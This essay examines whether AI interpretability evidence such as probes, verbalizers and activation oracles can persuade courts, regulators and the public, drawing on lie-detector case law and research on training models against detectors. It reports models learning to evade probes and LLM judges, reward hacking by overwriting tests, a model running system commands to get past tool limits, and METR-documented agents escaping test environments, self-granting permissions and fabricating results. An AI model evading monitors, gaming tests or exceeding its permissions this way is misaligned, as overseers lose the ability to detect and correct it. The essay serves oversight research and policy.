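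The press has already treated such output as a model's thoughts. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* covered the research under the subheading "Models secretly think about the evaluator without saying so." Anthropic encouraged this reading with its own title for the research, which described turning Claude's thoughts into text. A single article doesn't show how readers reacted, but it suggests that a verbalizer's output can reach the public much more easily than a probe score can.

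A verbalizer's output can be easy to read without being easy to verify. A transcript contains what the model itself wrote, and outside records can sometimes confirm what it did next, whereas a verbalizer's output is another model's account of the first model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the verbalizer's claims about the text the model was processing, and found that broad themes were right more often than specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A lawyer or journalist would naturally want to quote the most specific lines, even though these are the least reliable.

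Claims about what a model believes are harder still to check, because nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their measure of evaluation awareness is useful for comparing situations but does not give the probability that a model thinks it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the verbalizer's output indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Even at words right next to an open statement of suspicion, the output did not mention suspicion. A regulator who concluded from that output that the model did not suspect a test would have been wrong.

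The usual evidence for a description is that the second copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about descriptions of people. If someone at a party asks about "the man drinking a martini," listeners may identify the right man even though his glass contains water.

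*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early experiment by a researcher named Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the process was working, "not that the descriptions are good." Simple probes did better at classifying the same activations. A company could truthfully tell a court that its tool was right 95.7% of the time on such a test, and the court might easily mistake that figure for how often the tool's descriptions are accurate.

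The rebuilding score does carry some information about truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. The effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the score is nevertheless the main criterion users of these tools apply. Better training may help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested on three families of models, that limited the growth of invented details while keeping the descriptions equally useful.

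Activation oracles could appeal to officials even more, because an official could ask them questions about the model's activations. But *Activation Oracles* warns that its oracles often give wrong answers and are not trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted the scores of their own oracles by about 10%. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a confident but made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. A question also hints at which answer would sound plausible, as a leading question does to a witness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can appear to read a model's thoughts when it is only reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that.

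A readable sentence from a verbalizer is much stronger evidence if it leads to something people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Anyone could understand those examples without trusting the verbalizer. Evidence other than behavior, such as training data, may therefore be able to support an internal finding, although strange behavior prompted this search.

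### Lie detectors in American courts

American courts have already had to rule on machines meant to detect deception from measurements of a person's body. Judge Jane Stranch's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012) was the first in the country on whether a criminal court should admit lie detection by fMRI, a scan that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies treated nursing home patients, was charged with billing fraud. He wanted to show the jury fMRI results suggesting he was truthful when he said he had billed in good faith. The trial court refused, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

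Stranch relied partly on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to be based on reliable methods that were applied reliably. Steven Laken, whose company sold the test, reported accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, where volunteers typically lied about something like a staged theft. In a later study of a staged sabotage, accuracy fell to 71%. Nobody knew the error rate for people facing real charges, and it was unclear how anyone could measure it, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. He was also 63, older than anyone in Laken's studies.

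The way Laken ran the test further weakened the evidence. One scan indicated that Semrau was honest about one set of charges, and another that he was deceptive about a second set. Laken blamed fatigue, tested him again on the second set, and got the result the defense wanted. He also discounted the failed scan because the test had "a huge false positive problem." In one study, it correctly identified truthful people only about 6% of the time. Stranch worried that an examiner could cite this problem to justify retesting anyone until they passed.

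She also upheld the exclusion under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if it is too likely to mislead the jury. The defense had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so the defense could have hidden a failed test. The test could also show only whether Semrau had been truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true.

A developer that offered a court a clean probe reading as proof of its model's honesty would face most of these objections, as would a state that offered a high reading as proof of deception. A probe does have some advantages over a brain scan. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, test it on lies they planted themselves, and let both sides repeat the test on an identical copy. They could therefore measure some error rates far better than Laken could. But they lack confirmed cases of scheming, so for scheming they,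 like Laken, have no known truth to test against.

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a military rule that banned all evidence from polygraphs, which record bodily responses such as heart rate and breathing. Edward Scheffer, an airman charged with using methamphetamine, wanted to introduce a favorable result. The Court held that the ban did not violate his right to present a defense. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his opinion that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable." Some laboratory studies put the accuracy of a common technique at about 87%, while critics said field studies showed it to be little better than tossing a coin.

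Thomas gave two further reasons, which only three other justices joined. One was that jurors might be so impressed by a polygraph's "aura of infallibility" that they stopped judging the witness for themselves. The other was that every case would turn into a dispute about the test, including whether the examiner had asked the right questions and whether the subject had used tricks to beat it. A trial involving a probe could likewise require days of testimony about thresholds and training data.

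Both rulings left open the possibility of admitting such evidence. Scheffer's case established only that a government may ban polygraph evidence, and some federal courts let the trial judge decide whether to admit it. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes the Semrau opinion as accepting that a better technology, perhaps one "not yet envisioned," might someday be admissible.

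Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting from Thomas's opinion, pointed out that the military had given hundreds of thousands of polygraph tests and routinely used the results in its own decisions. He thought this showed that the government's ban on polygraph evidence in its courts was unreasonable. The military's practice is also a long-running precedent for using a doubtful detector to decide whom to question further, without expecting it to convince a jury.

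### Whether evidence from inside sways ordinary people

Thomas feared that jurors would believe a lie detector too readily, whereas Greenblatt expects people to give evidence from a model's internals too little weight to take strong action on it. Experiments on how people respond to neuroscience offer some evidence about which is more likely.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others merely restated the finding, and half of each kind included neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. The 81 people untrained in the subject rated the bad explanations −0.73 on average without the neuroscience and 0.16 with it, on a scale from −3 to 3. The neuroscience barely changed their ratings of good explanations. It also swayed students in a neuroscience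 course, but not experts.

Brain images mattered much less. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that people found an article more convincing with a brain image. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), running ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They combined their data with the original results and concluded that the image had little or no influence. In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues again found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, and that adding brain images did not increase the effect.

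If these results carry over to AI, a verbalizer's sentences might impress people more than a colorful picture of activations would. But participants in these experiments had nothing at stake when they rated explanations, and they heard no opposing expert. McCabe, Castel and Matthew Rhodes tested something closer to a real dispute in 2011, when they had people read a summary of a criminal trial. Readers gave more guilty verdicts when the evidence against the defendant included an fMRI lie detection test than when it included a polygraph or no lie detection. When a cross-examination questioned the validity of the fMRI test, guilty verdicts fell to about the same level as with no lie detection.

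That result suggests Thomas and Greenblatt could both be right. An internal finding may persuade people who hear only one side, but be far less persuasive once a developer's expert explains how it could be wrong. So a public warning might succeed for a while with evidence that would fail in court.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how lay people or officials weigh evidence from an AI model's internals against a transcript. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe the same suspected model to everyone, then show one group a probe score, another a verbalizer's sentences and a third a transcript of a harmful act. Half of each group would also read the developer's rebuttal, and everyone would decide whether to delay the model at a stated cost. The most important participants would be officials who would make such decisions, because Greenblatt's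 prediction and Amodei's hope are largely about them.

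## How private use affects public evidence

A developer that gets a worrying probe reading will usually try to fix the model. Suppose the company in the planted-password case retrains its model until the probe scores are no higher with the passwords than without them. The retraining may have removed a hidden aim, or it may have changed the model's activations or wording so that the probe doesn't detect an aim that is still there. Both outcomes produce the same clean reading, so an outsider who sees only the retrained model can't tell which one occurred, and the developer may not know either.

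### Training against a detector

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. If the developer deducts points whenever a probe flags a response as dishonest, honest responses become more common, but so do dishonest ones that the probe misses. If dishonesty also earns points, perhaps because people like flattering answers, undetected dishonesty scores highest.

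Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how often a model lies after training with a lie detector. They built about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one pair, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened after its app recommended unsuitable content to children. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. These scores stood in for human raters who prefer a comforting lie unless something warns them. The model lied in 8% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% after training with one that caught 57%.

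Lying at random would have been a poor strategy even against the weaker detector. The average lie would have earned

0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29

points, compared with 1 for the truth. Lying paid because training steered the model toward the lies that the detector missed. A detection rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

The training method also affected how often the model lied. When the model learned from a fixed set of paired answers instead of trying out its own, it lied less than 25% of the time with any reasonably good detector. It had far fewer chances to discover which lies the detector would miss. A strong penalty for departing from an honest starting model also reduced lying.

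Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only by writing differently. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the activations of the model they were training, as a real developer probably would. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could get full marks on programming problems by overwriting the tests. They penalized it when a probe fired, but in most runs it still learned to cheat.

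To find out how the model evaded the probe, the researchers ran the same responses through the original model. If the probe scored a text lower in the trained model than in the original, the trained model's activations had shifted. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first found ways of cheating that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted later, once cheating was common. The shift is the more worrying kind of evasion because it could stop other internal tools from working while the text looks the same as before.

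Wong and colleagues then built a better probe from examples of this cheat they had collected in three earlier runs. Penalizing the responses it flagged suppressed the cheating, even in new runs that presented the problems in a different order. But the activations still shifted in those runs, lowering the probe's score by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. An outsider would have seen good behavior and low probe scores, with no sign that the probe had partly stopped working. When the researchers discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them, the activations did not shift, though the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed.

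*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports a milder result. Wehner and Fritz used a probe to choose between pairs of a small model's replies to abusive comments, and trained the model to prefer the less toxic reply. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. After training, a probe not used in the training still had an AUROC of 0.938, and a newly trained one had 0.926. When an ordinary text classifier chose the replies instead, these figures were 0.866 and 0.770, so in this case training on internals harmed detection less than training on text did.

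Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe their results as noisy. Their remedy, training a new probe afterwards, also requires new examples with reliable labels. These are easy to get for toxicity, which anyone can see in the text, but there are no confirmed examples of scheming. All three studies used small models and misbehavior that the researchers could recognize without the detector, so they could tell whether training had removed the behavior or only the signal the detector used. A developer worried about scheming would not have that check.

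### Choosing between models with a detector

A developer can leave the detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a simple example. Suppose only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one, meaning one with the aims its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer trains against the test, every model will pass, and the chance that a given one is aligned probably stays near 10%. If it tests each finished model, throws away the failures and starts again with another idea, the chance that the first model to pass is aligned is

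(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The post compares this to giving money to someone who speaks French. A donor who stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase will probably find a French speaker. If the donor puts up a poster with the phrase on it, people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes, and few developers could afford that with their largest models. The 50% chance of alignment also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, but a commenter objected that they may well work or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt would still mean a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass after two failures would mean only about 1%, because the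 failures suggest that none of the ideas works. An outsider who hears only that the final model passed can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's statement that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview is useful to outsiders because it rules out the kind of training most likely to teach a model to evade the features. It does not rule out weaker selection, since the company sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed, and problems they missed would have remained. A few such fixes favor undetected problems far less than scoring every response with the features would, but the effect grows with each round of fixes.

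Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that outsiders should examine how a developer's responses to what it sees in training accumulate. If a developer sees alarming reasoning in a chain of thought and adds examples of nicer reasoning to the training data, that may be sensible. But if the developer does this enough times, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to write reassuring thoughts. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is too much. A log of what the developer saw and how it responded would at least let someone else judge.

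### Keeping a detector in reserve

Cundy and Gleave also recommend checking the trained model with a detector that played no part in its training. A commenter on *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* explained why internal tools are especially valuable for this. A developer that trains on behavior can still check the chain of thought, and one that trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If it also trains on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, it has nothing further to check.

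The post defends research on such training. It argues that people usually accept training on behavior, which is also an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that there are many methods for reading internals, which may not all fail together. A model that has learned to evade a linear probe might still be readable with an activation oracle. The post describes regularly retraining the probe while the model trains, for example every 100 steps, as a greater concern, because this could produce a model that probes can't easily read. It also says that today's interpretability tools are probably not good enough to serve as a final check, in which case there would be less to lose.

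A detector held in reserve offers little protection if it has the same weaknesses as the one used in training. In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues penalized the model when another AI system, acting as a judge, classified its code as cheating. The model began to surround its cheating with explanations and printed test results, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that had no role in the training also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy. The researchers suggest that stronger judges might have been more accurate.

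Developers may soon have a commercial reason to train on model internals. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released a test version of a training platform and used it to reproduce a method that rewards models based on probe outputs. The post argues that the main danger is training on every reliable method until none is left. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* likewise recommends training on some measures of alignment and holding others back.

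Such a policy is hard for outsiders to verify. A developer could claim to have reserved a probe when it had consulted the probe after every repair and kept the versions with the lowest scores. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a detector that the developer had never been able to run.

### What a quiet fix does to the record

Fixing a model also changes what outsiders can find. If the developer in the planted-password case replaces the version that produced the high scores, a regulator who tests the product will find nothing unusual. The earlier readings, and perhaps the earlier weights, exist only inside the company.

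The Mythos Preview system card shows how much public evidence depends on the developer's choices. Anthropic says the training episodes in the card are a few examples "out of many more." In one, the model had a task to do in a web browser and concluded that its tools were inadequate. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run system commands, while a feature labeled "security bypass" was active. Readers know about this episode only because Anthropic published it, and they can't tell whether the examples are typical, unusually mild or unusually serious. The internal analyses also used early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behavior they illustrate may not represent the final model's.

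Apollo thinks earlier versions of a model may contain evidence that the final version lacks. A model that has just begun to scheme may still need to write out some of its reasoning. Later in training it may stop doing so, or learn which actions its developer can detect. Apollo's post gives a probability of more than about 50% that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable during training but much harder to find afterwards. This is one researcher's judgment, and Apollo intends to offer the assessments that the post recommends. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also says an assessment should cover whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

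Many unpublicized fixes are good engineering. When Anthropic found a task with a missing file-deletion tool, repairing the task was better than leaving it broken to preserve evidence. A developer can make the repair and still preserve the evidence by keeping the old version and recording why it made the change.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows how much outsiders can check using published documents. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets, or settings unavailable to customers. At the time, the US export-control directive had also taken both models offline.

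Simula's reviewers also found that the card reported a UK AI Security Institute result but played it down under a reassuring headline. The institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers considered this the clearest case of a model looking better in the document than the evidence justified. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas. Careful readers can correct for the emphasis given to a published result, but not for a result the developer left out. Internal findings are especially easy to leave out because nobody else can run the tools on a closed model.

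### Reasons for confidentiality

A developer may have good reasons not to publish an internal finding. A detailed account of how a model got around a safeguard could help someone else do it. Publishing a detector could let others train models to evade it, and the published description could end up in future models' training data. Transcripts may contain customers' data.

Developers may also withhold results to protect themselves, since a written record of high deception scores could hurt them in court. If companies expect every recorded warning to become evidence against them, some will record fewer warnings or run fewer tests. Legal protection for companies that promptly investigate and report problems would reduce this incentive, but it should not excuse companies that ignore them.

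The people who would gain most from disclosure often don't need the sensitive details. Anthropic had never run such monitoring at that scale before, so it does not expect most of the problems its features flagged to be unique to Mythos Preview. Other companies' models may have similar faults. A rival that knew what kind of training task had caused the trouble could look for them without seeing the probe's weights. A regulator could notice the same fault at several companies that had each treated it as an isolated bug.

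Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret that need different protection. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so an outsider could examine it on the developer's computers, with strict limits on how much can leave. An algorithmic idea may fit in a few sentences that an outsider could remember, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

### Inspectors with inside access

An inspector who can see a developer's private evidence is an audience between the company's staff and the public. The inspector can ask how often a probe has been wrong, rerun it on an earlier version of the model, and compare its readings with what the model did. The public then receives a conclusion they can understand, but they have to trust the inspector instead of judging the probe themselves.

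METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the largest public example. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

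A legislator can understand that conclusion without reading any activations. The conclusion also concerns several companies, so it is harder to dismiss as one developer's marketing or a rival's attack. The incidents are mostly agents' actions, which suggests that even specialists with inside access still rely heavily on behavior. An inspector can use internal findings to help interpret that behavior and can say how much the conclusion depends on those findings.

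The public has some reason to trust METR because it takes no payment from companies, though it accepts free use of their models. METR still depends on the companies' cooperation, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. It also reviews developers' own risk assessments, and lists a second risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

Access also varies between agreements. After four cybersecurity tests of its models reached real systems, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation were much narrower. According to The Decoder, METR would like investigators in serious cases to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the deepest inquiries, they would also retrain a model without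 part of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. Retraining could help show whether a fix had dealt with the cause, which examining the finished model cannot do.

Apollo suggests starting with less access: a developer could run an outside group's tests on several intermediate versions of a model and send back the results. Later, the group could examine only the training data used between two versions that behaved very differently, or study an old training run whose details are less sensitive. This work can be done during training, so it need not delay a release.

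Inspectors can also keep secrets from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August audit of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an auditing organization. The audit kept AVERI's questions hidden from Google and Gemini's weights hidden from AVERI, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Google therefore couldn't train the model on the questions in advance. A reserved detector needs the same protection. An inspector might one day keep a probe secret in a similar way, although the probe would need access to activations, and recordings of activations are also sensitive.

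Google received the audit report privately, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so outsiders learned that a well-designed audit had taken place but not what it had found. MINT Research adds that the auditors still had to trust Google at some points in the process.

Government evaluators working inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could follow a model through training and see a faulty version before the developer replaced it. They would not need an invitation, and they could report to an agency that could block the release. They would need enough expertise to challenge the developer's researchers, many of whom could offer them better-paid jobs. The public would also need a way to check the evaluators.

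*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a review process, led by the National Security Agency, in which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. As of August, the process had no published criteria, and the White House said it would keep the framework secret. If such a review approved a model despite a worrying internal finding, outsiders could not tell whether the evaluators had explained the finding, overlooked it or given way to political pressure.

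### Checks that others can repeat

People don't have to trust an inspector as much if they can repeat part of the inspection. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that even when an inspector's software is public, people outside the inspection can't confirm that the system tested is the one they are using, or that a published transcript is complete. Tang wants the public to be able to replay safety tests without companies having to reveal secrets.

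She draws a comparison with reproducible builds in software, which let independent people compile a program from the same source and check that they get an identical result. They do this by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes its hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the contents.

A developer could publish hashes of the model, the probe, its threshold and the test transcripts before anyone knew the results of an internal test. An inspector could later confirm that the developer had not swapped the model or adjusted the probe. The public could compare the hashes in the inspector's report with the ones published earlier, without seeing any of the files.

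However, a hash can't show that the developer included everything. A company could run 20 tests and publish hashes for the best one. To prevent this, it would have to register each test before running it, so that others could notice a missing result. A hash also can't show that a probe detects deception. The method can settle disputes about whether the evidence is genuine, which would leave more time for the harder dispute about what it means.

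### Commitments fixed in advance

A developer can also limit its own discretion by announcing before a test what it will do if a detector fires. Research on training against detectors shows that such a commitment would have to cover training as well. If it only required that the detector not fire at release, the developer could comply by training the model against the detector.

A useful commitment would also limit how many versions of a model the developer may test and require the developer to report any that fail. Suppose a detector catches a misaligned model 90% of the time, and the developer makes ten slightly different versions. If all ten are misaligned and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

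Whoever sets the threshold can make the promise strict or almost meaningless. In the AgentDecept benchmark, lowering the probe's false positive rate by one percentage point meant that it caught two thirds fewer cases. A developer would prefer fewer false alarms, while its critics would prefer to catch more cases and might care too little about delaying safe models. The two sides could choose the threshold using tests on innocent and deliberately deceptive models, run by someone with no stake in the release.

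The threshold can be public even if the detector is secret. De Mooy notes that the United States did this for decades with export controls, publishing limits on things like encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods classified, so companies knew when the rules applied to them. She contrasts a process that has published thresholds and deadlines with one that depends on officials' discretion and their relationships with companies.

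Enforcement is harder when the developer writes the rules and runs the detector. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety commitments, requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview. But the company states that the policy did not require its more costly decision, to withhold the model from general release, so it could have released the model without breaking the policy.

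An outside enforcer would need to know that the detector had fired. An inspector could receive the readings directly, at the same time as the developer, and publish only whether they had crossed the agreed threshold. Under the SAFE AI proposal, government evaluators could do this and the commerce secretary could act on the result. In the planted-password case, the developer would give the inspector the probe and its threshold before retraining, and preserve the original model. The inspector would then test both versions with a second probe that the developer had never seen. If the original model scored high on both probes and the retrained model scored high only on the second, the developer would have strong reason to suspect that retraining had removed the signal the first probe detects without fixing the problem.
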